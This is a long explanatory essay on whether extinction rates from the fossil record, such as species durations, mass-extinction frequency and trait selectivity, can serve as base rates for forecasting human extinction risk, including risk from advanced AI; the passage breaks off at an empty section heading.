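# Can extinctions in the fossil record inform estimates of risk from new technologies?

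## Why would anyone use fossils to forecast risk from technology?

Extinction is the death of the last member of a species. Over 99% of the species that have ever lived are extinct, and fossils are the main evidence of when they died out and, less often, of why. Palaeontologists collect that evidence to understand the history of life. More recently, other people have used it to study how likely humanity is to die out, and whether a new technology such as advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might cause that.

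The risk of human extinction is hard to estimate because nobody has ever observed one. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the possible causes, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) concludes that researchers "must fumble in the dark with what we have". One approach is to list the known hazards, estimate the chance that each would kill everyone, and add the chances up. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) argue that this sum is hard to trust because the individual estimates are very uncertain and the list may leave out a hazard nobody has thought of.

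Asking experts doesn't settle much either. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) revisits a survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, but individual answers ranged from 0% to 100%. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) says in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he didn't really know how much he should worry.

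### Borrowing evidence from other cases

A forecaster without direct evidence can use similar past cases, called a reference class. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred in those cases, and it is the starting point for a forecast. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) uses car insurance as an example. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of crashing from past accidents among drivers in the same city, then narrows the set by age or type of car.

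The method also works for rarer events. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* (Steinhardt, 2023) counted the events that killed at least 1% of the world's people within a decade. There have been 11 since 1500, a base rate of about 2% a year. For events that killed at least 10%, the rate is about 0.2% a year, or one every five centuries.

The case for starting from past extinctions comes mostly from research on forecasting. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo, who argued in 1993 that forecasts based on comparable past cases are much more likely to be realistic than forecasts based on the details of the case at hand. The best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust it. People also tend to fix on a number and adjust from there anyway, and they judge probabilities close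 to zero badly, so the number they start from should have some basis.

Forecasting risk from past events depends on finding a suitable reference class, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that existential risk from AI has none. Extinct species are one candidate, since they at least provide many actual cases of extinction.

### Extinction as a yearly chance

Most extinctions in the fossil record are background extinctions, which occur at the ordinary pace between mass extinctions. For example, a grazing mammal might die out as its grassland slowly dries up. A mass extinction is a geologically short interval in which an unusually large share of widespread groups disappears. Researchers commonly count five. The latest came at the end of the Cretaceous, 66 million years ago (Hatfield and colleagues, 2025, *The greatest extinction event in 66 million years?*), and killed all the dinosaurs except birds.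 Each of the five killed more than 75% of species, according to figures ÓhÉigeartaigh quotes. Using a lower threshold, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite 13 more, for a total of 18 in 541 million years.

Extinction rates are usually measured in extinctions per million species-years, or E/MSY. A species-year is one species existing for one year, so 1,000 species over 1,000 years make a million species-years. If one of those species dies out in that time, the rate is 1 E/MSY, which for a single species means a one-in-a-million chance of extinction per year.

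To get from a yearly chance to a forecast, researchers usually assume a constant rate. Suppose a species runs the same small chance of extinction, μ, in every year of its existence. Its chance of getting through one year is 1 − μ, its chance of getting through two is (1 − μ)², and over t years the product comes very close to

chance of surviving t years = e^(−μt)

where e is about 2.718. The mean species duration, the average time between a species' origin and its extinction, is then 1/μ.

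Forecasters often assume that a mammal species lasts a million years on average, which is a round figure. That gives μ = 0.000001 per year, or 1 E/MSY. The chance of surviving a century is then e^(−0.0001), or 99.99%, so the chance of extinction is about 0.01% per century, or one in 10,000. The same conversion works for any rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite an estimate for mammals as high as 1.8 E/MSY, which makes μ 1.8 in a million per year and the risk about 0.018% per century.

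In this model, species durations vary widely around the mean. At 1 E/MSY, the mean is a million years, but half of all species are extinct by about 690,000 years and 37% last more than a million. The model also assumes that a species' age does not affect its risk of extinction. A species that has already lived 300,000 years has, on average, another million ahead of it, the same as a new species. Under this model, subtracting humanity's age from a typical mammal species' duration therefore does not give the expected time left.

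If the extinction rate is constant, a graph of the share of species still alive at each age will be a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Studies of these survivorship curves go back to one by the biologist Leigh Van Valen in 1973, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take them to show that a constant rate is a good approximation for a wide variety of groups. The rate does vary, because extinctions come in pulses. Steinhardt puts the rate during a pulse at roughly two to ten times the background rate, measured over periods of a million years. The formula still holds if μ is the average rate over the interval in question.

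Even this simple model can help test a claim. According to *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025), the writer Henry Gee expects humanity to die out within 10,000 years, partly because only one of the many hominins (humans and their extinct close relatives) is left. At 1 E/MSY, the chance of extinction within 10,000 years is about 1%, and at several times that rate it is still only a few per cent. Gee's forecast would therefore have to rest almost entirely on his other reasons, which include falling births, low genetic diversity and climate change.

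### Natural and anthropogenic risk

An extinction rate estimated from fossils covers the hazards that killed those species. Natural risk comes from hazards that earlier humans also faced, while anthropogenic risk comes from human activity. In *Will we cause our own extinction?*, Ord (2015) uses an asteroid impact as an example of a natural cause and nuclear war as an example of an anthropogenic one. Ord thinks the fossil record can provide a rough upper bound on natural risk, but that it is very difficult to put an upper or lower bound on anthropogenic risk.

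Some hazards have both natural and human causes. A new disease may arise in nature and then spread by aeroplane. A government might mistake a minor asteroid strike for a nuclear attack and retaliate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat a natural disease that spreads through modern travel as a boundary case, whereas ÓhÉigeartaigh groups natural pandemics with human-linked threats because human contact does so much to spread them.

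The fossil record is hard to use for forecasting risk from technology because extinct species had little or no technology. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that in 3.7 billion years of life, no other species has created threats to its own existence comparable in size to those humans have created. If that is right, the fossil record contains no extinctions caused by a species' own technology, which are what forecasters of technological risk most want to count.

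In September 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* that a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. A rate of one extinction per million species-years (1 E/MSY) gives a chance of 0.001% over ten years, which is ten thousand times lower. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the lower one reflects the hazards that ended other species, and none of those species faced AI. But the gap is large enough that it's worth asking whether fossils can help assess the higher figure at all.

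### Three inferences that often run together

People who bring fossils into this debate draw three different inferences from them, and each yields a different kind of number.

**Species durations as a base rate for natural risk.** If species like ours last about a million years, the natural risk of human extinction is probably around one in a million per year. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use species durations this way, but mainly as a check. They get their own upper limit on natural risk from how long humans have already survived. The result is a yearly chance of extinction from all natural causes combined, including any that nobody has identified.

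Researchers who study particular hazards, such as those whose work ÓhÉigeartaigh reviews, use mass extinctions and other effects of past impacts and eruptions to judge what a similar shock would do today. The asteroid that struck 66 million years ago was about ten kilometres across. Some scholars think an impact of that size would threaten human extinction, while others expect some populations to survive. This evidence helps them estimate severity, the chance of extinction if the shock occurs. A forecast also needs the shock's frequency. Flood basalts, the vast lava flows that geologists link to several mass extinctions, occur about once every 20 to 30 million years. Even if every one were certain to kill all humans, they would add at most about 0.0005% to the risk of extinction per century.

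**Extinctions after a new species arrived, as an analogy for AI.** Many large mammals disappeared between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, as humans spread into new regions. Steinhardt and Freitas-Groff both ask what such cases imply about the arrival of a machine more capable than people, as does a forum post whose title states its conclusion, *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*. Steinhardt argues that most predators don't wipe out their prey, because the prey evolve defences and the predators starve when prey becomes scarce. A newcomer is dangerous when the residents have had no time to adapt to it and it does not depend on them for food. In Steinhardt's view, AI has similar properties: it can copy itself, it adapts quickly, and people are not adapted to it.

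The newcomer analogy also gives a conditional figure, the share of existing species that die out once a more capable one has arrived. To turn that share into a forecast for AI, a forecaster must also judge, without evidence from fossils, how likely a more capable AI is and how closely its arrival would resemble that of a new species.

Someone can consistently accept one of these inferences and reject another. For example, they might agree that mammal species last about a million years and still think the newcomer analogy is worthless. Or they might take the analogy very seriously but consider the million-year figure irrelevant, because nearly all of that time passed without a newcomer of this kind. Arguments go wrong when they use evidence for one inference to support another, such as treating a low natural extinction rate as a reason for calm about AI without further argument.

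### Extinction, catastrophe and disempowerment

The word "risk" also covers several outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines human extinction as the disappearance of all living members of *Homo sapiens*. It defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of meaningful human influence over civilisation's long-term course, with no realistic way to regain it. People could survive disempowerment, perhaps even in comfort. A catastrophe that kills many people differs from both because survivors may recover.

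Sienicki and Sienicki point out that predicting human extinction needs its own argument, because people live in many places and in very different circumstances. Anyone who predicts it has to explain why intervention, adaptation and plain survival would fail everywhere, which is harder than showing that a technology could cause a terrible disaster.

Forecasting surveys differ in which outcome they ask about, and the answers depend heavily on it. The question that Kauk analyses joins extinction and disempowerment in one sentence, so a researcher who answers 10% may have either in mind. A 2022 tournament kept extinction apart from catastrophe, which it defined as the death of at least 10% of the world's people within five years. Its organiser, Ezra Karger, gives the results in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential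 risks*:

| Outcome by 2100, from any cause | Subject experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe | 20% | 9% |

Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests. The experts' estimate was six times the superforecasters' for extinction, but only about twice as high for catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of people, both from any source and directly from AI, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

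Species durations are evidence only about extinction. Researchers measure them from the first and last fossils of a species, so a population crash followed by a recovery doesn't change them. For example, researchers once thought that the eruption of Toba, a supervolcano, nearly wiped out humanity 74,000 years ago. More recent evidence makes that unlikely, but the recorded duration of *Homo sapiens* would be the same either way because the species survived.

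Disempowerment leaves even less of a trace, since a species can lose most of its range to a rival and still survive for a very long time. Freitas-Groff estimates how much a newly capable species takes from the others, but that estimate relies largely on data about living species, such as the share of land that humans use and the decline of wildlife populations.

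## How long do species last, and how well is that known?

A million years is a round figure for how long a mammal species lasts, and estimates vary widely. The highest published extinction rate for mammals is nearly 80 times the lowest, largely because researchers measure different things and correct for different gaps in the evidence.

### Reading a duration from fossils

Palaeontologists measure a species' duration by dating its oldest and youngest known fossils and taking the time between them. If an antelope species first appears in rock 3.1 million years old and last appears in rock 2.3 million years old, its recorded duration is 800,000 years.

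The antelope almost certainly existed for longer, since it's very unlikely that anyone will find the first or last members of a species. If a species lasted D years and left n fossils scattered at random over that time, the recorded duration will on average be

D × (n − 1)/(n + 1)

A species' recorded duration is the time between its oldest and youngest known fossils. If fossils are equally likely to date from any point in the species' existence, the recorded duration is on average two thirds of the true duration with five fossils and one third with two. A species with a single known fossil has a recorded duration of zero.

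Gaps like these are normal. According to Scientific American, most organisms left no fossils, and scientists have identified only a tiny fraction of those that did. *Building a High-resolution Digital Geological Timeline*, a 2025 conference abstract from Nanjing University, reports that first appearances are hard to determine even for index fossils, the species geologists use to mark boundaries in time, so the boundaries may need revision.

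Fossil dates can also be rough. Fossils of different ages sometimes mix in the same seafloor sediment, and Pinson (2026), in *Paleontologists Spent 20 Years Dating Thousands of Fossils*, reports that the mixing seems to depend mainly on how fast the sediment builds up. Palaeontologists often record only whether a species is present in each interval of about a million years (Кадук 2026, *Все происходило иначе*, in Russian), which is as long as many mammal species last.

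Missing fossils make recorded durations too short, but missing species probably make the average duration too long. A rare species that lived in one valley for 50,000 years will probably leave no trace, so the species in fossil databases tend to be common and widespread, and such species also tend to last longer. In Astronomy's *The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs was a bit selective*, the palaeontologist Daniele Silvestro points out that earlier corrections could not allow for differences between regions or species in how thoroughly people have collected fossils. Missing species and uneven collecting probably make extinction rates look too low for the average species. This may matter less for a forecast about humans, who are common and widespread.

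**Pseudoextinction** is the disappearance of a species from the fossil record because it evolved into another. Palaeontologists give the later form a new name, so the earlier one appears to go extinct even though its descendants lived on. Counting these cases as extinctions shortens the average species duration and raises the estimated extinction rate. An estimate of how often species die out without descendants should exclude them, but they often cannot be identified from bones alone.

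Humanity's age depends on the same kind of decision. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list possible starting points: 200,000 or 315,000 years ago for the oldest anatomically modern fossils, 588,000 for the split from the Neanderthals, and 2 million for the origin of the genus *Homo*.

Many databases count genera, which are groups of closely related species, because species are hard to tell apart. But a genus survives until its last species dies out. Suppose a genus has three species, each with an extinction rate of 1 E/MSY, and no new ones form. On average, each species lasts a million years, but the genus lasts 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 million years, or about 1.8 million. Every species of *Homo* except ours is extinct, for example, but a count of genera would include no extinction for *Homo*.

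### Estimates for mammals

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected the main estimates for mammals. The highest comes from a 2011 paper by Anthony Barnosky and co-authors on whether a sixth mass extinction had already begun. Michael Foote and David Raup produced a lower one in 1996 from fossils of the Cenozoic, the era since the dinosaurs died out. John Alroy's estimate, also from 1996, is for North American mammals and counts genera. *Estimating the normal background rate of species extinction* (De Vos, Joppa and colleagues, 2015) gives the lowest estimate, using family trees built from the DNA of living species.

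| Estimate | Evidence | Extinction rate | Implied mean duration | Risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnosky | Fossil species | 1.8 E/MSY | 560,000 years | 0.018% |
| Foote and Raup | Fossil species | 0.4 E/MSY | 2.5 million years | 0.004% |
| De Vos and colleagues | Molecular family trees | 0.023 E/MSY | 43 million years | 0.0002% |
| Alroy | Fossil genera | 0.165 per million genus-years | 6 million years (genus) | Not comparable |

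The two estimates from fossil species differ by a factor of 4.5, probably in part because they handle missing fossils differently. Foote and Raup worked out how to use the durations of fossil species to estimate how much of the record is missing. Suppose, for example, that a palaeontologist divides time into equal intervals and finds 200 species in only one interval, 80 whose fossils span two and 64 whose fossils span three.

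1. The number falls from 80 to 64 between two intervals and three. If the extinction rate is constant, 80% of species survive from one interval to the next.
2. With a complete record, the same ratio would hold one step earlier, and there would be 80/0.8 = 100 species in a single interval.
3. There are actually 200. The excess comes from species that lived longer but left no known fossils in their other intervals. The ratio, 100/200, gives the chance that a species leaves a fossil that someone finds in any one interval: 50%.

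The gap between estimates from fossils and molecular trees is much larger, a factor of 17 even with the lower of the two fossil estimates. A molecular tree contains no extinct species, so researchers infer extinction from its shape. Suppose each lineage produces new species at a rate λ and dies out at a rate μ. Through most of the tree, the number of lineages with living descendants grows at a rate of about λ − μ. Close to the present, it grows at about λ, because species that formed recently have not had time to die out. The difference between these two growth rates gives an estimate of μ.

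However, the upturn can disappear if fewer new species formed as time went on, and researchers may then infer almost no extinction where there was plenty. The biologist Daniel Rabosky argued against the whole approach in a 2010 paper, *Extinction rates should not be estimated from molecular phylogenies*. De Vos and colleagues, who knew of this debate, simulated what happens when the assumptions fail and found that errors in individual trees partly cancelled out across large sets of trees.

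Their second argument for a low rate was that they found no sign of a recent, widespread decline in diversity before humans. They concluded that extinction must be slower than diversification, the rate at which new species form minus the rate at which species die out, which they put at 0.05 to 0.2 species per million species per year. But steady or growing diversity shows only that species form at least as fast as they die out. If a group gains 1.1 species and loses 1.0 per million species per year, its diversification rate is 0.1 and its extinction rate is ten times as high.

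A mean duration of 43 million years for a mammal species is hard to believe, because that is about two thirds of the time since the dinosaurs died out. Live Science's *How long do most species last before going extinct?* gives an average of 1 to 2 million years for mammals from one source and 3.21 million for Cenozoic mammals from another. These correspond to rates of about 0.3 to 1 E/MSY. Pseudoextinction explains some of the difference, since a lineage in a molecular tree doesn't end when palaeontologists would give it a new name. Still, the fossil estimates look like the better guide for mammals.

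De Vos and colleagues settled on about 0.1 E/MSY, not 0.023, as typical across land plants and animals. There is no consensus on that figure. Live Science cites Stuart Pimm, one of the co-authors, for a rate of around 1 E/MSY.

The 80-fold spread in estimates of the background rate is a serious problem for working out how much faster species are dying out today than in the past. It matters less for a forecast of human extinction this century, because even the highest estimate gives a risk of about one in 5,600.

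### Hominins

Hominins are a closer reference class for humans than mammals in general are. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite a 2018 study that found hominin species lasted a median of about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record.

These are medians, the age by which half of species have died out, so they need a different conversion from the one for means. With a constant extinction rate, half the species remain when e^(−μt) = 1/2, which gives

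μ = ln 2 / median ≈ 0.693 / median

The uncorrected median gives 1.1 E/MSY, or a risk of 0.011% per century, and the corrected median gives 0.71 E/MSY, or 0.007% per century. Treating the medians as means would make both rates about 44% too high.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues remark that hominins seem to die out faster than typical mammals. That is true if the mammal extinction rate is Foote and Raup's 0.4 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY), but not if it is Barnosky's 1.8.

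The hominin figures are also uncertain, because palaeoanthropologists recognise only a couple of dozen species at most and disagree about several. Splitting one long-lived species into two lowers the median duration, and merging two has the opposite effect. Individual durations vary a lot, with *Homo erectus* lasting more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. Our own lineage probably drove some other hominins extinct, so these durations reflect more than asteroids, eruptions and changes in climate.

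### Is the risk really constant?

All these conversions assume that a species' risk of extinction does not change as it ages. The main support is Van Valen's 1973 paper, *A new evolutionary law*, which found roughly straight survivorship curves in many groups. Van Valen's explanation, which became known as the Red Queen hypothesis, is that a species adapts but so do its predators, parasites and competitors, so its risk of extinction does not fall.

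However, a curve for a whole group can hide large differences between species. Suppose half the species in a group have an extinction rate of 0.2 E/MSY and the other half have a rate of 2 E/MSY. The average for new species is 1.1 E/MSY. After a million years, 82% of the lower-rate species are still alive but only 14% of the higher-rate species, so the average rate among survivors has dropped to about 0.46 E/MSY. Each species' own rate has stayed the same, but a species that has already lasted a long time is more likely to have the lower rate.

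Real species do differ in this way. Balisi, Casey and Van Valkenburgh (2018), in *Dietary specialization is linked to reduced species durations*, studied 40 million years of North American canids, the dog family, and found that species that ate the most or the least meat tended to have shorter durations.

Balisi and colleagues had predicted this, because a species that can use a broad range of resources may cope better when conditions change. If so, less specialised species should tend to last longer among other mammals too. Researchers can test this with a survival model, a statistical method used in medicine to compare how long patients live, by relating each species' duration to its traits, time of origin and ancestry. If time of origin and ancestry also affect duration, a single extinction rate for all mammals leaves out important differences between species.

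Pimm similarly told Live Science that some species last a very long time and others don't, so "the average doesn't really help you as much as you might think".

Whole groups of species show a clearer departure from constant risk. *中外学者发现海洋生物类群灭绝遵循“两阶段”模式* (马, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a study of 12 marine groups, including trilobites and ammonites. Each group rose to a peak of diversity, then declined for tens of millions of years or more as new species formed more slowly than old ones died out, until an environmental disaster wiped it out. In more than a thousand simulations, groups whose relative diversity stayed above 0.2 almost never died out, even after a shock on the scale of a mass extinction. Below that threshold, the risk of extinction rose exponentially.

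The study is about how groups lose their species, and a group with many species is safer partly because all of them have to die out before the group does. It doesn't follow that an individual species becomes more likely to die out when its relatives disappear, so the study doesn't support Gee's argument that humans are in danger because they are the last of the hominins.

A constant extinction rate is still a reasonable approximation for a forecast about the next century. A century is a tiny part of a species' lifetime, so a gradual change in risk with age would make little difference over that time. Sudden changes in the environment are a bigger problem for this approximation.

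### Extinctions come in pulses

Bidlauskienė (2026), in *VU Researchers Reveal Link Between Climate Regime Shifts and Mass Extinctions*, reports that a team led from Vilnius University identified five long-lasting states of Earth's climate and carbon cycle over the past 539 million years. Life was most vulnerable during the comparatively abrupt shifts between these states. A long-run average combines these dangerous periods with the much longer calm ones.

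Five mass extinctions in 541 million years is an average of one every 108 million years, or a chance of about one in 1.1 million that another begins in a given century. The wider count of 18 gives one every 30 million years, or about one in 300,000 per century. Five events is a small sample, compatible with a true average anywhere from about one every 46 million years to one every 330 million if mass extinctions occur at random.

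Smaller pulses are more common. David Raup's "kill curve" plots the average waiting time for extinction events of each size. According to Space Daily's *The fossil record suggests extinction crises killing 10% of species occur roughly* (2026), Raup estimated that an event that kills 10% of species happens about once per million years, and one that kills around 65% about once per 100 million. These are averages over an uneven history, so a long gap since the last event doesn't mean another is due.

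By the same figures, small, frequent pulses contribute more to the average extinction rate than mass extinctions do. Losing 10% of species every million years amounts to 0.1 E/MSY, while losing 65% every 100 million years amounts to 0.0065 E/MSY, about 15 times less. Most species therefore died out between mass extinctions. This makes species durations mainly evidence about ordinary dangers, such as a drying habitat or a new competitor, and only weak evidence about rare global disasters. They are less useful for forecasting human extinction as a result, because humans live almost everywhere and would be hard to wipe out without a global disaster.

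How dangerous a mass extinction is at any given moment also depends on how long it takes. Suppose one kills 75% of species at a steady rate over T years. Then e^(−μT) = 0.25, so μ = 1.386/T:

| Time taken to kill 75% of species | Extinction rate during the event | Risk per century for an average species |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 1,400 E/MSY | 13% |
| 100,000 years | 14 E/MSY | 0.14% |
| 1 million years | 1.4 E/MSY | 0.014% |

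During a mass extinction that lasts a million years, a species' risk of extinction per century is no higher than the highest background estimate for mammals. The risk per century is about a thousand times higher if the mass extinction takes only a thousand years.

### How sudden were the five?

Кадук gives the usual view that most of the species that vanished at the end of the Cretaceous died out within a year or two, and that the other mass extinctions took 100,000 years or less. This is hard to check directly. Scientific American notes that older studies could usually date changes in biodiversity only to within about ten million years, because they grouped fossils into long geological periods.

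In October 2026, news reports described an AI analysis that challenges this view for three of the five. The primary source is a conference abstract that the palaeontologist Shuzhong Shen of Nanjing University presented at a Geological Society of America meeting on 12 October. Parolari (2026), in *Una inteligencia artificial ha revisado 540 millones de años de fósiles*, describes the conclusions as preliminary.

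The AI model, OneStrata, has the same basic design as a language model, but it learns which species occur together in rock layers rather than which words occur together in text. It uses those patterns to predict when each fossil was laid down. Caruso (2026), in *Científicos analizaron fósiles con IA y reconstruyeron las grandes extinciones*, says the team used 31,044 rock sections, 183,514 species, about 2.85 million fossil records and 449 high-precision dates. Older methods search for the ordering of fossils that best fits all the sections, which becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 species, even on a supercomputer. Shen says in an interview with 金 (2026), *中国科学院院士沈树忠：AI赋能地层学解锁地球“档案”*, that OneStrata can process 100,000 species in a few days.

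The team reconstructed the history of more than 110,000 marine species. Two mass extinctions stood out as sharp collapses: the end of the Ordovician, about 444 million years ago, and the end of the Permian, about 252 million years ago. The other three, in the late Devonian and at the ends of the Triassic and the Cretaceous, looked weaker or more gradual.

Parolari puts the resolution of the timeline at about a thousand years, while InternetUA's *Шість сотень мільйонів років під мікроскопом* (2026) puts it at several thousand. Both figures describe the spacing of a statistical reconstruction, not the precision of dates for individual fossils. Shen says that the model can only use data people have already collected, and that geologists still need to check its identifications of fossils.

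The end-Cretaceous result is the most surprising. Губайловский points out in *Возможно, трех из пяти массовых вымираний видов на Земле просто не было*, another Russian-language report, that many rock sections show an abrupt change in animal life exactly at the 66-million-year boundary. The boundary also has a layer of clay rich in iridium, a metal rare in Earth's crust but common in asteroids, and Mexico has a giant crater of the right age.

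Missing fossils could make a sudden extinction look gradual. If a thousand species all die on the same day, the last known fossil of each will come from some time before that day, earlier for rare species and later for common ones, so the species will seem to disappear one after another. Palaeontologists call this the Signor–Lipps effect, after two researchers who described it in 1982. It could account for part of the OneStrata result if the model doesn't fully correct for it. But the effect should also make the extinctions at the ends of the Ordovician and the Permian look gradual, and those look sudden in the OneStrata result. To explain the difference this way, someone would have to show that the fossil record is better around those two events than around the other three.

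If the result holds up, there have been two abrupt mass extinctions in about 540 million years instead of five, and the chance of one beginning in a given century falls from about one in 1.1 million to one in 2.7 million. That would make little difference to a forecast for this century, since both probabilities are tiny. It also wouldn't change estimates of how often asteroids hit Earth, which don't depend on how quickly marine species disappeared afterwards.

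## Which traits predicted survival, and do humans have them?

An average extinction rate doesn't account for differences between species, so a forecaster who starts from the average for mammals should adjust it if humans have traits that made extinction more or less likely in the past. Selectivity is the degree to which a trait changes the odds of extinction. Most of what palaeontologists know about it comes from clams, snails and other seafloor animals, which leave far more fossils than land mammals do.

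Between mass extinctions, genera that lived over a wide area were much more likely to survive. During mass extinctions a wide range helped less, and the other traits that mattered differed from one event to the next. Humans live almost everywhere, so this evidence is much more encouraging about ordinary dangers than about global ones.

### Measuring the effect of a trait

The usual method is logistic regression. Researchers list the genera alive in some interval of time, record which of them had died out by the end of it, and fit the equation

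ln(q/(1 − q)) = a + bx

Here q is a genus's chance of extinction, x is a trait such as the size of its range, and a and b are fitted to the data. The ratio q/(1 − q) is the odds of extinction, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25. Each extra unit of x multiplies the odds by e^b, so each unit halves the odds if b is −0.69 and has no effect if b is zero.

Suppose a genus living in one marine province, a region of the sea with its own characteristic animals, has a 20% chance of dying out in an ordinary interval. Its odds of dying out are then 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If each additional province halves the odds, a genus in four provinces has odds of 0.25 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or about 0.03, which is a 3% chance.

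Now suppose a mass extinction raises the risk for the one-province genus to 75%. If each further province still halved the odds of extinction, the four-province genus would have a 27% chance of dying out. If each further province cut the odds by only 10%, that chance would be 69%, only slightly lower than for the one-province genus. A mass extinction can therefore hurt widespread genera both by raising the risk for every genus and by reducing the protection that a wide range gives.

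Missing fossils make extinction rates harder to measure, since a genus may disappear from the record only because nobody has found its later remains. Biologists who ring birds have the same problem when they don't recapture a bird, and palaeontologists have borrowed their method, which estimates both the chance of surviving and the chance of being found. Suppose 100 genera are known from one interval and 60 of them are found in the next. If palaeontologists find 75% of the genera that were still alive, about 80 survived, and the extinction rate was about 20% rather than the 40% suggested by the raw count.

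### A wide range protects, mostly in ordinary times

Payne and Finnegan (2007), in *The effect of geographic range on extinction risk*, ran a logistic regression on a global database of seafloor invertebrates covering about 500 million years. They measured the range of a genus by counting the tectonic plates on which its fossils occur. For the great majority of that time, widespread genera were significantly more likely to survive, even after the analysis accounted for each genus's abundance and number of species. Range made less difference in mass extinctions and several smaller crises. They attribute this to worldwide disturbances affecting animals with similar bodies and habits wherever they live, which leaves fewer safe places.

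*Reduced strength and increased variability of extinction selectivity during mass extinctions* (Monarrez, Heim and Payne, 2023) compared range with body size in 6,562 genera. The genera came from five classes of seafloor animals: bivalves (clams and their relatives), gastropods (snails), trilobites and two classes of brachiopods, which have clam-like shells but belong to a separate branch of the animal kingdom. The fossils dated from 485 million to one million years ago.

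The study covered 81 ordinary intervals and the five mass extinctions. It measured a genus's range in each interval as the greatest distance between any two of its fossils, and body size as the volume of specimens pictured in scientific papers. It put both traits on a common scale to compare the effect of a typical difference in range with that of a typical difference in size.

| Class | Wide range, ordinary times | Wide range, mass extinctions | Body size, ordinary times | Body size, mass extinctions |
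|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bivalves | Strong protection | Weaker protection | Smaller genera died more | No clear effect |
| Gastropods | Strong protection | Weaker protection | Smaller genera died more | Smaller genera died more |
| Trilobites | Strong protection | No clear effect | No clear effect | Larger genera died more |
| Brachiopods (both classes) | Strong protection | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

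In ordinary times, geographic range had a larger effect than body size in every class. The results for mass extinctions are harder to interpret, because "no clear effect" can mean that range didn't matter or that five events were too few to reveal an effect.

Monarrez and colleagues also tested whether traits affected extinction risk differently during mass extinctions than at other times. They found evidence that geographic range did in bivalves and gastropods, where a wide range still gave some protection during mass extinctions. In the three classes where the protection seemed to vanish, the best-supported model gave range the same effect in all intervals. It's therefore safer to conclude that the protection weakened than that it disappeared.

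Missing fossils could also create part of this pattern. Suppose range has no effect on survival, but palaeontologists never find the later fossils of 20% of the narrow-ranging genera that survive. If 10% of all genera die out in an ordinary interval, 28% of the narrow-ranging ones will seem to die out, and their odds of extinction will look 3.5 times as high as those of widespread genera. If 75% die out in a mass extinction, 80% of the narrow-ranging ones will seem to die out, and their odds will look only 1.3 times as high.

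Monarrez and colleagues let the chance of finding a genus vary with time and body size, but not with range, so some of this error may remain. The error probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, because Payne and Finnegan still saw an effect of range after allowing for abundance, which makes genera easier to find.

A genus can be rare because it lives in few places, uses few kinds of habitat or has small local populations. *Long-term differences in extinction risk among the seven forms of rarity* (Harnik, Simpson and Payne, 2012) compared these kinds of rarity across 500 million years of marine fossils. Geographic range affected extinction risk most, followed by breadth of habitat. Local abundance had little effect.

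### Survival that is neither random nor earned

Other traits also lost their value in mass extinctions. *Mass extinctions and macroevolution* (Jablonski, 2005) compares bivalves that live on the seafloor, such as scallops, with bivalves that burrow into it, such as cockles. Over the 140 million years before the end of the Cretaceous, burrowing genera lasted longer, and the median durations of the two groups differed by 50%. In the mass extinctions at the ends of the Permian, Triassic and Cretaceous, both groups suffered about equally.

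In the late Cretaceous, clam and snail genera lasted longer if they had many species and most of those species were widespread, but neither feature helped them survive the mass extinction that followed. Whether a mollusc's larvae fed in the plankton also made no difference to its survival in that extinction, although snail lineages repeatedly evolved larvae that didn't, both before and after it.

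Jablonski argues that mass extinctions are selective. In each of the five, genera with wide geographic ranges survived better in most of the major groups that researchers had studied. The palaeontologist David Raup had named this kind of survival "nonconstructive selectivity" in 1984. Survivors differ from victims, but often in features that have little to do with the adaptations that natural selection favoured in the millions of years before. A well-adapted, dominant and long-established group can disappear because it lacks a feature that had mattered little until then.

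If Jablonski is right, a species' past success is weak evidence that it would survive a global disaster. We could then infer very little from humans' ability to outcompete other large animals about how we would cope with several years of darkness.

Jablonski lists the trilobites and brachiopods of the end-Ordovician extinction among the groups in which a wide geographic range helped. Monarrez and colleagues found no clear benefit for either group when they combined all five mass extinctions. Both results can be true, because an effect in one event can disappear in an average of five. Jablonski's list also draws on separate studies, some from the 1970s, that used different methods, and it has an exception, the sea urchins at the end of the Cretaceous.

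This argument depends on the geographic range of the whole genus. A genus can be found worldwide because one of its species lives everywhere or because it has a different species in every region. At the end of the Cretaceous, the ranges of the individual species made no difference to whether the genus survived. *Homo* has only one species left, so the species and the genus have the same range. But the genus has no other species that could survive elsewhere if humans died out.

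It can also be hard to tell which trait affected survival. Bryozoans are tiny animals that live in colonies. Those with complex colonies resisted ordinary extinction well but did worse than simple ones in the mass extinctions of the Paleozoic, the era that ended 252 million years ago. However, genera with complex colonies also tended to have narrower ranges, so the complexity itself may not have made them more vulnerable.

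### Does one mass extinction predict the next?

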